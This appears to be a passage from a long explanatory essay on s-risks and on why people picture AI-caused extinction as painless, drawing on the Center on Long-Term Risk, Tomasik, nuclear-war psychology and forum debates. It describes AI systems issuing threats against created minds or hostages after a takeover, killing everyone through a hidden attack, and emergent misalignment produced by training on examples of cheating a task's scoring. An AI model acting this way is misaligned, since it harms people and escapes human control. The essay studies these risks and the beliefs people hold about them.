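The Center on Long-Term Risk now spends much of its time on this problem. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes work on "safe Pareto improvements", ways of bargaining that leave every side at least as well off as it would otherwise have been. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that if talks broke down, they would accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, provided that the simulated soldiers couldn't feel anything. The group has begun drafting policies that would make AI systems more likely to bargain this way, and plans to present them to AI companies.

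The victims of a threat could be minds that an AI created for the purpose, as many as its computers could hold. They could also be living people, such as hostages an AI might keep after a takeover, if the party being threatened cared about them.

### Deliberate cruelty by people

Some people want others to suffer, and advanced technology could remove the limits on how much suffering they can cause. Sotala and Gloor point out that a government could keep prisoners alive indefinitely and heal every injury, so that punishment never had to end. They also imagine vast online games in which the characters are conscious and exist only for players to hurt. Players today kill thousands of opponents in a single game, so the victims could far outnumber the players.

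*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay from February 2026, argues that the worst futures may come from an AI that faithfully obeys a fanatic. It defines fanatics as people who are absolutely certain they are right, divide humanity into good and evil, and are willing to use any means. It counts fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Making AI obey its owner would not help in this case and could make things worse.

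The essay reports a survey of 1,084 people about eternal punishment. It counted people who agreed that we should build a hell for evil people if there wasn't one already, chose "forever" when asked how long such people should be in unbearable pain, and said at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents met all three conditions in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

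If the sample was split evenly among those six countries, there were about 180 people in each, so 12 percent would be about 22 people. Agreeing with a statement in a survey is very different from building a hell when you have the chance, and some respondents may have been expressing anger or religious belief. The survey does suggest that the wish for endless punishment isn't confined to a few sadists, and one percent of today's population would be about 80 million people.

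An AI might also become malicious during training without anyone intending it. Researchers have found that a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples can start to behave like a malicious character in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. The Center on Long-Term Risk contributed to the original paper and later helped show that examples of cheating on a task's scoring can be enough to cause the effect. The group also led work on a partial remedy, in which trainers openly ask for the bad behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it as a habit. It is also testing whether games that one player can win only at another's expense make a model spiteful, but has not yet published this research.

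These results weaken the assumption that only a malicious programmer could produce a malicious AI, though a chatbot that writes cruel things is very different from an AI that wants people to suffer.

Of the possible causes of s-risks, human cruelty most clearly threatens people alive today. The first victims of a cruel ruler would be prisoners, minorities and political opponents, as they were under twentieth-century totalitarian regimes. Uploads and other digital minds would be at risk only later, if the ruler had the technology to make them.

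### Whether extinction would prevent the suffering

Tomasik argues that an AI that killed everyone might not end suffering, because it would go on to create workers, experiments and simulations of its own. He made up scores for how much suffering might follow under an uncontrolled AI and under one with goals inspired by human values. Negative numbers represent suffering.

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | AI with human-inspired goals |
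|---|---|---|
| Workers and subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | none listed |
| Wild animals, real or simulated | none listed | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none listed | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none listed | −15 |
| Expanding the physical universe, if possible | −100 | −70 |
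| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none listed | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228.2 |

Human values could reduce suffering in some cases and increase it in others. Empathy might lead people to design workers and experiments that involve less suffering. But people also like stories, games and company, so they would probably create many more conscious minds than an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and some of those minds could have terrible lives.

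The totals are too close to support a ranking. If Tomasik had given unforeseen improvements a score of 70 instead of 50, the AI with human-inspired goals would have come out slightly better. He says that the analysis has "huge error bars" and that something he left out could outweigh everything in it. One thing he left out is the death of eight billion people in the first scenario. His scores cover only what happens after the extinction, not whether it would be painful.

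Tomasik thinks the danger may be greatest when developers know enough to give an AI roughly human values but not enough to stay in control of it. A participant in a LessWrong discussion described a similar idea as a landscape, where each point is a superintelligence that humans might build and its height shows how good the result would be. Most of the landscape is a flat plain of AIs that kill everyone "without fuss". A tall, narrow peak in the middle represents AIs with the right values. The peak is surrounded by a pit, far deeper than the peak is high, of AIs whose values are almost right.

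In this picture, safety research that falls slightly short could be worse than none, because it would move humanity from the plain into the pit. If the pit were ten times as deep as the peak is high, the attempt would be worthwhile only if researchers reached the peak more than ten times as often as they fell into the pit. The participant concluded that the plain would be preferable if the pit was more likely than the peak.

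The picture leaves out a good deal. Tomasik's scores suggest that the plain might contain plenty of suffering after humanity's death. The death itself might involve a lot of turmoil, as it does in the Sable story. The picture also doesn't show how wide the pit is, or how likely developers are to end up there when they are trying hard to avoid it. Gloor replied in the discussion that the pit was probably extremely bad compared with anything today, but that most of the suffering in it would be accidental and therefore much less intense than what an AI could cause on purpose. He thought the choice between working to prevent extinction and working to prevent s-risks depended on how much weight a person gives to suffering.

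DiGiovanni concludes, more mildly, that research on making AI share human values doesn't reliably increase or reduce s-risks. It could prevent an indifferent AI from exploiting digital minds, and give people more time to think before they settle space. It could also cause near misses or give a cruel ruler a powerful tool.

The possibility of futures worse than extinction also matters for a wider argument about what people who care about the long-term future should prioritize. Bostrom has proposed that they should simply make an existential catastrophe as unlikely as possible. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that focusing only on this would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless. If some futures would be worse than extinction, and the good ones vary widely in value, it also matters which future people survive into.

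### How a rare outcome can dominate the calculation

Those who give s-risks priority usually concede that the worst ones are unlikely, and argue that they would be bad enough to matter anyway. An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the badness of extinction be 1. Suppose that extinction has a 10 percent chance of happening, and that an s-risk outcome a thousand times as bad has a 0.1 percent chance. Multiplying each probability by the badness gives the expected badness:

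Extinction: 0.10 × 1 = 0.1

S-risk: 0.001 × 1,000 = 1

The s-risk is a hundred times less likely than extinction, but it contributes ten times as much to the total expected badness. If it were only ten times as bad as extinction, its expected badness would fall to 0.01, a tenth of the figure for extinction, and the priorities would be reversed. Keeping the original badness but lowering the probability to one in 100,000 has the same effect. Nobody can estimate the probability or the badness to within a factor of a hundred, so the calculation can support almost any conclusion.

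Christiano guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than familiar existential risks, and that the available ways of preventing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. If so, an s-risk would have to be about 1,000 times as bad as extinction for work on it to do as much good.

He also warned that averaging across moral views can mislead, because the result depends on which outcome you choose as the unit. Suppose you give a 50 percent chance to each of two views, one on which the s-risk outcome is two million times as bad as extinction and one on which it is only twice as bad. If extinction is the unit, the s-risk is on average about a million times as bad. If the s-risk is the unit, extinction is one two-millionth as bad on the first view and half as bad on the second. Those average to about a quarter, which makes the s-risk only about four times as bad as extinction. Your beliefs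 are the same in both calculations, and the two moral views don't share a unit that would settle which result to use.

### Objections and replies

Experts don't agree even roughly on how likely s-risks are. Sotala and Gloor call them comparable to extinction in severity and probability. DiGiovanni, also writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, says the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction. They may be thinking of different outcomes, because Sotala and Gloor also count futures in which only a small fraction of an enormous population suffers. Neither gives a testable figure.

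Critics also object that each scenario is a long chain of guesses. For an AI's workers to suffer on a cosmic scale, for instance, somebody has to build a superintelligence, it has to expand through space, digital minds have to be capable of suffering, and painless workers have to be more expensive than ones that suffer. If each step had a 30 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be less than 1 percent. The same objection applies to writing on AI risk more generally. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. According to a summary from Human-IST, a research institute at the University of Fribourg, the review found many bold claims that often lacked support.

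Defenders answer that there are many possible chains and only one has to come true. Ten independent scenarios with a 0.1 percent chance each would add up to about 1 percent. But the scenarios aren't independent. Nearly all the largest ones require digital minds that can suffer, and most require a civilization that spreads through space, so if either assumption is false, many of them are ruled out at once. DiGiovanni draws a better reply from history. Slavery and factory farming have both caused suffering on a huge scale, mostly because they were profitable and the people in charge didn't care enough about the victims. These examples make indifference a plausible cause, but they don't show how common it would be among superintelligent machines.

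The researcher Carl Shulman has given a reason to expect more happiness than suffering. An advanced civilization might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure, or as much pain, as possible. If both take the same energy, even a slight preference for pleasure would leave more happiness than suffering overall. Sotala and Gloor accept that this makes a mostly miserable universe less likely. But they note that the same technology would let someone produce extreme suffering as a threat, so total suffering could still be astronomical.

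A more practical objection is that nobody can foresee how today's actions will affect suffering in the distant future. DiGiovanni replies that we may not have to look so far ahead, because some changes that people might be able to influence within a few decades, such as an AI taking control with fixed goals, could be permanent. That helps only if people can tell which permanent states are worse, and the plain and the pit show how hard that is. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this difficulty seriously enough that its *2025 Plans* made the risk of its own proposals backfiring a research topic. Its later review says that some efforts to promote safer bargaining could make bargaining less safe. The field is also very small, with the group hoping to raise just $400,000 for its 2026 budget. DiGiovanni sees this neglect as a reason to think that useful work remains undone.

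The deepest uncertainty is about what can be conscious. If suffering requires a biological brain, an AI could run any number of simulations without hurting anyone, but if quite simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI might create countless victims by accident. Sotala and Gloor regard the question as unresolved. Tomasik quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, because humans seem to need it mainly for new and difficult tasks and a superintelligence might find very little new or difficult. Tomasik partly agrees, but expects that some of an AI's work, such as research and planning, would still require minds that could deal with the unexpected.

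Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that digital minds can suffer should cut the expected suffering to a tenth, but the total is still enormous if there are 10^25 minds around a single star. This reply has the same weakness as the earlier calculation, because in both a large enough population outweighs any doubt about whether its members feel anything.

Some s-risks don't depend on digital minds. DiGiovanni describes people spreading wildlife to other planets because they love nature, and so repeating the hunger and disease of Earth's history many times over. Wild animals may also be suffering on planets no one has visited. A cruel government could use AI to make the people it already ruled suffer. Yet if such a government imprisoned all eight billion people alive today, its victims would be only about one in fifteen of the people ever born. Their suffering might not meet Sotala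 and Gloor's definition of an s-risk unless the government lasted for many generations or prolonged its victims' lives. Even so, such a government is the most direct danger to living people in this literature.

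## Why people come to believe the end would be painless

Yudkowsky describes everyone dying in the same second but doesn't say it would be painless, and the longer extinction stories include cancer, hunger and war. Even so, some people think AI would kill us without anyone seeing it coming or feeling it, which sounds almost merciful compared with the futures that worry s-risk researchers.

### How common the belief is

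Nobody seems to have published a survey that asks people how they would expect to die in an AI catastrophe, or how much they would expect to suffer first. Pollsters usually ask how likely the catastrophe is and how much it worries people. YouGov, for example, asked Americans how likely AI was to end the human race, in a list with eight other possible causes, and how concerned they were about it. In 2024 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked people to name threats in their own words. In earlier surveys of that kind, about 7 percent of American respondents and 11 percent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

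Surveys have mostly asked even very worried people about the probability of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, before a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5 percent on average, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023.

The evidence that people believe the end would be painless comes from individual remarks. One forum commenter expected death by AI to be "very swift but not violent", citing Yudkowsky's scenario in which tiny machines release poison into everyone's blood. Another described the killing in AI 2027 as "an instantaneous extinction". An essayist reports that a notable fraction of people who hear about the risk say they don't really care if everyone dies, often because nobody would be left to be unhappy about it.

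These remarks show that the belief exists, but they come from a small and unusual group. Any account of its causes has to rely mostly on analogy, and the best-studied analogy is nuclear war.

### What people imagined about nuclear war

In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (1986), the social psychologist Susan Fiske reviewed more than 50 studies going back to 1945, most of them surveys of American adults. The typical person considered a nuclear war fairly unlikely, pictured complete destruction and did not expect to survive it. These beliefs varied little with age, sex, income or politics.

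In a telephone survey by Fiske and her colleagues, people's descriptions of how they pictured nuclear war had about twice as much abstract content as concrete. Respondents spoke more about ruined cities and barren land than about injured people, and a typical answer was that all the beautiful things in the world would be gone. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talked almost entirely about human misery.

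People also became surer that they would die in an attack. About 40 percent rated their chances of survival as poor in the 1950s, compared with about 70 percent by the 1980s. In the early 1950s, survey respondents described panic, food shortages and broken transport after an attack, and 68 percent thought the military could at least prevent heavy damage. By the 1980s, people no longer described the aftermath because they didn't expect to survive.

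People who expect to die at the start of a catastrophe have no reason to think about hunger, radiation sickness or caring for the injured, so they may not consider suffering at all, even if they never decided that death would be painless. One respondent in Fiske's survey said, "I hope I die with everyone else", and couldn't see any way to plan.

The rise from 40 to 70 percent doesn't show that people were comforting themselves, because nuclear weapons had become far more powerful and numerous, and many people had concluded that no nuclear war could stay limited. When researchers asked people about their feelings, they reported fear, terror and worry. Their answers may also have been abstract partly because the interviews were by telephone. Some therapists heard much more vivid descriptions from their patients, although those patients weren't typical of the public. The studies do show that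 people can expect total annihilation for decades while picturing very little of what it would do to anyone.

### The appeal of everyone dying together

Four years before Fiske's review, Brian Martin argued in *Critique of nuclear extinction* (1982) that most of the public was wrong to expect everyone to die in a nuclear war. He estimated that a war using most of the world's nuclear weapons would directly kill 400 to 450 million people, mainly in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union, and that starvation and epidemics might kill several hundred million more. By his estimate, about 4 billion people would survive, roughly nine-tenths of humanity at the time.

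Martin suggested several reasons why people, including many of his fellow peace activists, believed otherwise, and some of them involve comfort. Your own death can be especially frightening if you think of other people carrying on without you, and "somehow the death of everyone may be less threatening". If no one survives, you also needn't imagine living with the guilt of having done too little to prevent the war. If the war would end everything, there is nothing to prepare for and perhaps no point in acting at all.

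His other reasons are that activists may exaggerate a threat to get people to act, or to justify working on it instead of on poverty, and that Westerners may confuse the destruction of their own countries with the end of the world.

Martin thought the belief harmed the peace movement, which had not prepared for any outcome between peace and extinction. He warned that even a limited nuclear war might lead governments to suspend democracy and round up dissidents, and that life might not return to normal for years or decades. People can overlook intermediate outcomes when they think about AI, too. One forum commenter, who had spent almost a year in terror after reading Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* and later grew calmer, wrote that the only possible outcomes were death or a world in which everyone has the resources of a trillionaire. Somebody who believes this has no reason to think about dictatorship,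 a long blackout or the treatment of survivors.

Martin's estimate of the death toll now looks too low. In 1983 Carl Sagan and other scientists described the possibility of a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and crops fail around the world. Some later studies estimated that the famine could kill billions. If so, the public was closer than Martin to the right number of deaths. But most of those people would starve over months or years, so the public could still have been badly wrong about what dying would be like.

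He offered his reasons as suggestions and didn't test them. The satirist Tom Lehrer had already joked about the idea that people prefer to die together. His cheerful 1959 song "We Will All Go Together When We Go" points out that nobody would be left to grieve after a nuclear war. The psychologist Steven Pinker borrowed the title for his essay on AI safety and AI doom, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). One forum commenter seriously argues that many people take solace in the thought of everyone dying, because the only alternative they can see is a world that belongs to a tiny group of survivors.

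Others find universal death much worse than their own. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom*, Ruby, a LessWrong writer who had recently become a father, regrets that he can't even take satisfaction in knowing that the people and things he cares about will continue. Martin's suggestion may be true of some people, but not as a general rule.

### Eight billion deaths as a number

The number of victims may also weaken people's emotional response to extinction. Psychologists call this psychic numbing, in which emotions fail to keep up as a death toll rises. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on support for nuclear weapons in experiments with 2,957 American adults.

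The participants read a made-up news story about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win. They then chose between continuing the war and ending it with a nuclear strike. The strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians in some versions of the story and 2 million in others. The number of American troops who would die if the war went on ranged from 100 to 40,000, and one version gave no number.

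People who opposed nuclear weapons became more willing to use them as expected troop losses rose. Support for killing 2 million civilians was significant even when only 100 American troops were at risk. Slovic and colleagues attribute this partly to numbing and partly to people's greater concern for their own side.

Participants were also less likely to support a strike that would cut American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than one that would cut them from 8,000 to zero, although both would save 8,000 soldiers. You would expect this if, for example, people's feelings grew with the square root of the number of deaths:

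√8,000 − √0 ≈ 89

√20,000 − √12,000 ≈ 32

If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, saving the same number of soldiers would feel about a third as important in the second case, and the death of all eight billion people would feel only about 89,000 times as bad as a single death. The square root is an illustration, and Slovic and colleagues add that concern can sometimes fall as the number of victims grows.

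These experiments measured support for killing foreign civilians, so they can't show whether numbing makes people think extinction would be painless. They may help explain why people can discuss extinction so calmly. Numbing should have less effect when the victims are people you know, and extinction would kill everyone you know. One parent on a forum predicts that people who say extinction might not be so bad will tell "an entirely different story" once they realise that their own children could die soon.

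A more relevant finding may be that some people who are appalled by a strike that would kill thousands of civilians accept it as a lesser evil when the alternative would kill millions. An instant death could likewise seem acceptable beside decades of decline or endless misery. The forum commenter who expected a swift death had first asked whether it would be worse than a slow decline into cancer or Alzheimer's. Such comparisons can make an instant extinction seem more welcome without making it more likely.

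### Beliefs that relieve distress

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who led the work on gradual disempowerment, gives a more general account of how comforting ideas about AI could spread. Successionism is the view that the replacement of humanity by AI would be good, heroic or at least inevitable. Kulveit considers this view false and dangerous, but he asks why people might adopt it rather than whether it is true.

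He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts what will happen and tries to reduce its errors. Conflicting beliefs cause a similar error, which people feel as discomfort. An idea that removes the conflict can therefore spread even if it is false and harmful.

AI causes several such conflicts. The people who build it generally know the argument that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Many others are sad that human abilities may stop mattering, or have always believed that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all this discomfort by making the builders heroes and treating AIs as humanity's heirs, or "mind children", as the roboticist Hans Moravec called them. Kulveit describes successionism as one of the less common ways to resolve these conflicts. People more often tell themselves that the risk is low, or that the good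 guys should build AI first.

Kulveit doesn't discuss how people would die, but a painless end would fit successionism well, since AI is easier to compare to a child inheriting from its parents if the parents don't suffer. In a related forum discussion, one participant suggested asking young people who say that AIs should replace us whether they would be happy to watch the people they love die slowly and painfully for the same reason. If the question changes their minds, they had probably been assuming that nobody would suffer.

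Commenters on Kulveit's essay objected that anyone could dismiss a belief this way. People also reach their views by reasoning about ethics and consciousness, and it would be easy to explain the fear of AI in a similar way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they have secret knowledge about something enormously important. An essay on Just Tech places warnings about AI in a long tradition of apocalyptic prophecy and cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world. But a belief isn't false just because it is comforting, and those failed predictions don't show that AI is safe.

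Another commenter complained that people who study how ideas spread mostly want a scientific reason why their opponents are wrong, so they rarely make predictions or run experiments. Kulveit replied that he doesn't think most ideas spread by relieving discomfort. He looks for that explanation here because successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and because almost no philosophers endorse the forms he describes. His reply will satisfy only readers who already agree with him that the arguments for successionism are poor.

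Kulveit expects the discomfort to be strongest among people who are socially close to AI development, and to grow as human-level AI gets nearer. If people believe in a painless end because it relieves this discomfort, the belief should be more common among the staff of AI companies than among outsiders who have read the same scenarios. Researchers could test this, but nobody seems to have done so.

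### People who expect the end and stay calm

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, quotes from interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and aren't distressed about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, a board member of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, has multiple sclerosis. He describes ageing, his illness and AI as terminal conditions, and says he isn't very worried about deteriorating from the illness because he is "pretty sure the robots will kill me first".

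Gray says that AI will kill him before his illness does, but not that it will be painless. Ozy objected that a person who could expect another 47 years would be pretty upset to learn that only five were left. The interviewees replied that cancer, a car accident or a nuclear war could always have killed any of us early, so we have always been coping with that danger. People can be calm for this reason whatever they believe about pain.

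The full article in *Asterisk* magazine comes closer to the belief that the end would be painless. A hostile blog post from June 2026, *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism*, quotes a passage from the article that calls AI doom "a remarkably cozy catastrophe". According to the passage, people in past catastrophes could expect to starve or to die slowly of plague, while the AI version takes place in a rich, fairly peaceful world, at least for those who have time to worry about it. One interviewee recommends enjoying hot showers and escape rooms, and another suggests good whiskey and wine.

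The passage is mostly about life before the catastrophe, and it matches the race ending of AI 2027 much better than the Sable story or gradual disempowerment.

The blog post argues that the interviewees are performing a fear they don't really feel. It says frightened people do uncomfortable things, such as turning up at town meetings to stop a data centre. One of Ozy's readers also wondered about this, because the interviewees' life changes seemed mundane for people who expected the world to end.

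The research on nuclear war is a reason to be careful here. Fiske estimated that ordinary Americans in effect gave themselves about a one-in-three chance of dying in a nuclear attack, yet they seldom worried and mostly did nothing about it. They could believe in the danger without feeling it from day to day. She also describes "altruistic fatalists", who thought nuclear war was quite possible and couldn't be prevented, felt they should work for the good of humanity in the meantime, and reported little anxiety. They sound a lot like some of Ozy's interviewees.

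Ruby compares the danger from AI to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that you and everyone you love have it. He would take the truth, however painful, over any "comforting falsehood", and he blames the danger on people believing whatever is pleasant and convenient. He thinks it is legitimate to relieve a painful feeling by correcting a mistaken belief or improving the situation, but not by adopting a false belief or avoiding the subject so completely that you might as well not believe in the danger.

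He doesn't discuss whether death by AI would hurt, but the same rule would apply. You could take comfort in the prospect of a quick death if the evidence favoured one, but not because the alternatives were too upsetting to consider.

Ruby also notices a temptation to be too pessimistic. People often prefer a certain bad outcome to an uncertain one that is less bad, and he feels some pressure to raise his own p(doom) so that he can stop wondering. Bad news would also hurt less if he had already given up hope. The idea of a certain, instant death may appeal to people for the same reason, since they wouldn't have to wonder about shortages, survivors or how to protect their children. Someone who is very pessimistic about humanity's survival could therefore still be choosing to believe in the future that is easiest to live with.

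Writers can also reassure people without making any claim about how they would die. *You will be OK*, a post written out of concern for young people who read about AI risk, advises them to concentrate on the futures they can influence, which would be just as good advice if the catastrophe were slow. It also points out that a generation of Americans and Russians went about their lives under a real threat of nuclear war.

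### Taking "sudden" to mean "painless"

A simpler explanation than a wish for comfort is that people most often quote the fast scenarios, and readers assume that a sudden death doesn't hurt.

Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives an example of the first step. To show what the forecasters have in mind, the post quotes the passage from AI 2027 in which most people are "dead within hours", along with a much broader warning from the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. He sees perhaps a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI will stop you from living normally, whether through death, enslavement or side effects such as a major war. Many readers will find the drones and submarines of AI 2027 easier to remember than this warning. The protesters' slogan that Wennerberg quotes, "AI will kill us all", leaves out the manner of death.

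Wennerberg also complains about how flatly researchers talk about extinction. When Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave his guess at the chance of extinction, it sounded to Wennerberg like a fun fact about his colleagues' favourite card game. Other researchers obscure the danger with dry qualifications. Readers don't learn what extinction would be like from either style.

Yudkowsky and Soares may also encourage a simple picture of the end. On their book's website, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* answers that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone, and that unlikely exceptions shouldn't distract readers from this main point. The page also describes an AI that consumes the Earth for its resources, which needn't be quick. But someone who knows only the book's title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, could easily picture everyone dying at once.

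The second step, from "sudden" to "painless", comes naturally because we often console bereaved people by saying that the death was quick and the person wouldn't have felt anything. In AI 2027, however, only the start of the attack is sudden. The attack that the commenter called an instantaneous extinction takes hours.

The belief may rest partly on good reasoning. One forum commenter argued that a superintelligence would find it easier to kill everyone before they could react than to let them riot and bomb data centres for months. Yudkowsky expects a hidden attack for much the same reason. This is a reason to expect a fast attack, but it doesn't show that the attack would be painless.

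The commenter was replying to the essayist, who had noticed that many people don't seem to mind the idea of extinction. The essayist suspects that everyone dying at once sounds like a thought experiment, neat and not very sinister, partly because nobody could ever see it happen. The essayist thinks we would more likely watch our families and friends die over a long period, from hunger and illness because they had no money, or from the heat of a vast construction boom. People would grow more confused and might never learn what had happened. This is also a guess, and the essay gives no probabilities.

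Another participant thought many people were too unhappy to mind if the world ended. Someone else replied that 81 percent of Americans in a 2025 Gallup poll said they were satisfied with their personal lives. Unhappiness might explain why some people are indifferent to extinction, but it probably isn't the reason most indifferent people feel that way.

An experiment could help show whether people believe the end would be painless because they have read that it would be or because the belief comforts them. Researchers could give one group Yudkowsky's same-second passage, another a summary of the Sable story, and a third only the statement that AI kills everyone, then ask all three how long people would take to die and how much it would hurt. If people mostly repeat what they have read, the first group should expect much less pain than the second. If the belief relieves distress, the most anxious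 people should be the most likely to expect a painless death, even after reading about years of cancer. The third group's answers would show what people assume when they are given no details.

Both explanations could be partly right. The plain one has slightly more support for now, because the two forum commenters who stated the belief most clearly each mentioned a fast scenario. But two comments are very little evidence, and people could have chosen fast scenarios because they wanted comfort.

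### Whether to warn about suffering instead

If people are unafraid of extinction because they imagine it as painless, campaigners could talk about suffering instead. *AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* proposes this, mainly to influence politicians and the heads of technology companies. It argues that these leaders are used to warnings that everyone could die, and that the warnings haven't made them slow down. People already ask them for their p(doom), and the essay suggests also asking for their "P(suffering)".

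The essay argues that medieval nobles built cathedrals, paid for monasteries and went on crusades because they feared hell more than death. It also argues that leaders see the power to kill everyone as something to acquire before their rivals do. They might feel differently about a machine that could keep their own children in pain.

The essay then considers selfish older leaders, who may want AI to advance quickly in the hope that it will greatly extend their lives. Suppose that such a leader could expect 10 more years if AI developed slowly, and that racing ahead offered equal chances of immediate death and 100 more good years. Racing would be worth 50 years on average, so it would look like the better bet. Now suppose that 1 percentage point of the good outcomes became 10,000 years of misery, with each miserable year cancelling out one good year:

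Without the risk of misery: 0.50 × 100 = 50

With it: (0.49 × 100) − (0.01 × 10,000) = −51

The figures are invented, but they show how a small chance of prolonged suffering could change a selfish person's mind. Like other calculations about s-risks, this one has the weakness that its result depends on the assumed probability. Somebody who put the chance at one in 10,000 would still want to race.

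The essay also argues that emphasizing suffering would have practical benefits. Regulators could forbid AI systems to control people through threats or pain, and could act as soon as a system did so, without settling how likely extinction was. Animal welfare and human rights groups might also join the cause. The essay acknowledges that suffering on this scale is less likely than extinction, but recommends emphasizing it because it might be more persuasive.

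One commenter didn't think the warnings had failed because "you and all your children and grandchildren might die" sounded too mild. The commenter argued that s-risks are even more speculative than extinction, and that talk of hell would make them easier to dismiss as religion in scientific language. The author replied that a religious connection might help with the Trump administration, and that powerful people seem to stop listening when they hear about extinction. As an example, the author said that Sam Altman had told the Senate that AI might kill everyone, and that people had thought he meant lost jobs.

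The commenter pointed out that fear of extinction does seem to motivate many climate activists, such as Extinction Rebellion's. Complaints about AI's water use also get attention, because it is happening now and anyone can measure it. The author answered that Republicans were the most important people to persuade, and that they detest Extinction Rebellion.

The nuclear research gives the proposal little support. Most people in Fiske's review already had horrific images of nuclear war but did nothing about it, perhaps because they didn't think they could make a difference. Martin cited experiments, including some on smoking, in which strong accounts of a danger changed people's behaviour less than milder ones. He advised the peace movement to say less about the dangers and more about what people could do. The essay is aimed at leaders, who have more power to act, but it offers no evidence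 that they would respond differently.

More frightening warnings could also do harm. The forum commenter who spent almost a year in terror had been reading about sudden extinction, not prolonged suffering. A campaign that stressed the worst outcomes because they were persuasive would also invite the criticism Martin made of the peace movement, that it had prepared people for an extreme case and neglected the rest. Campaigners who want to correct the idea of a painless end could talk about war, illness and hunger, which people already understand and which don't depend on whether a digital mind can suffer.
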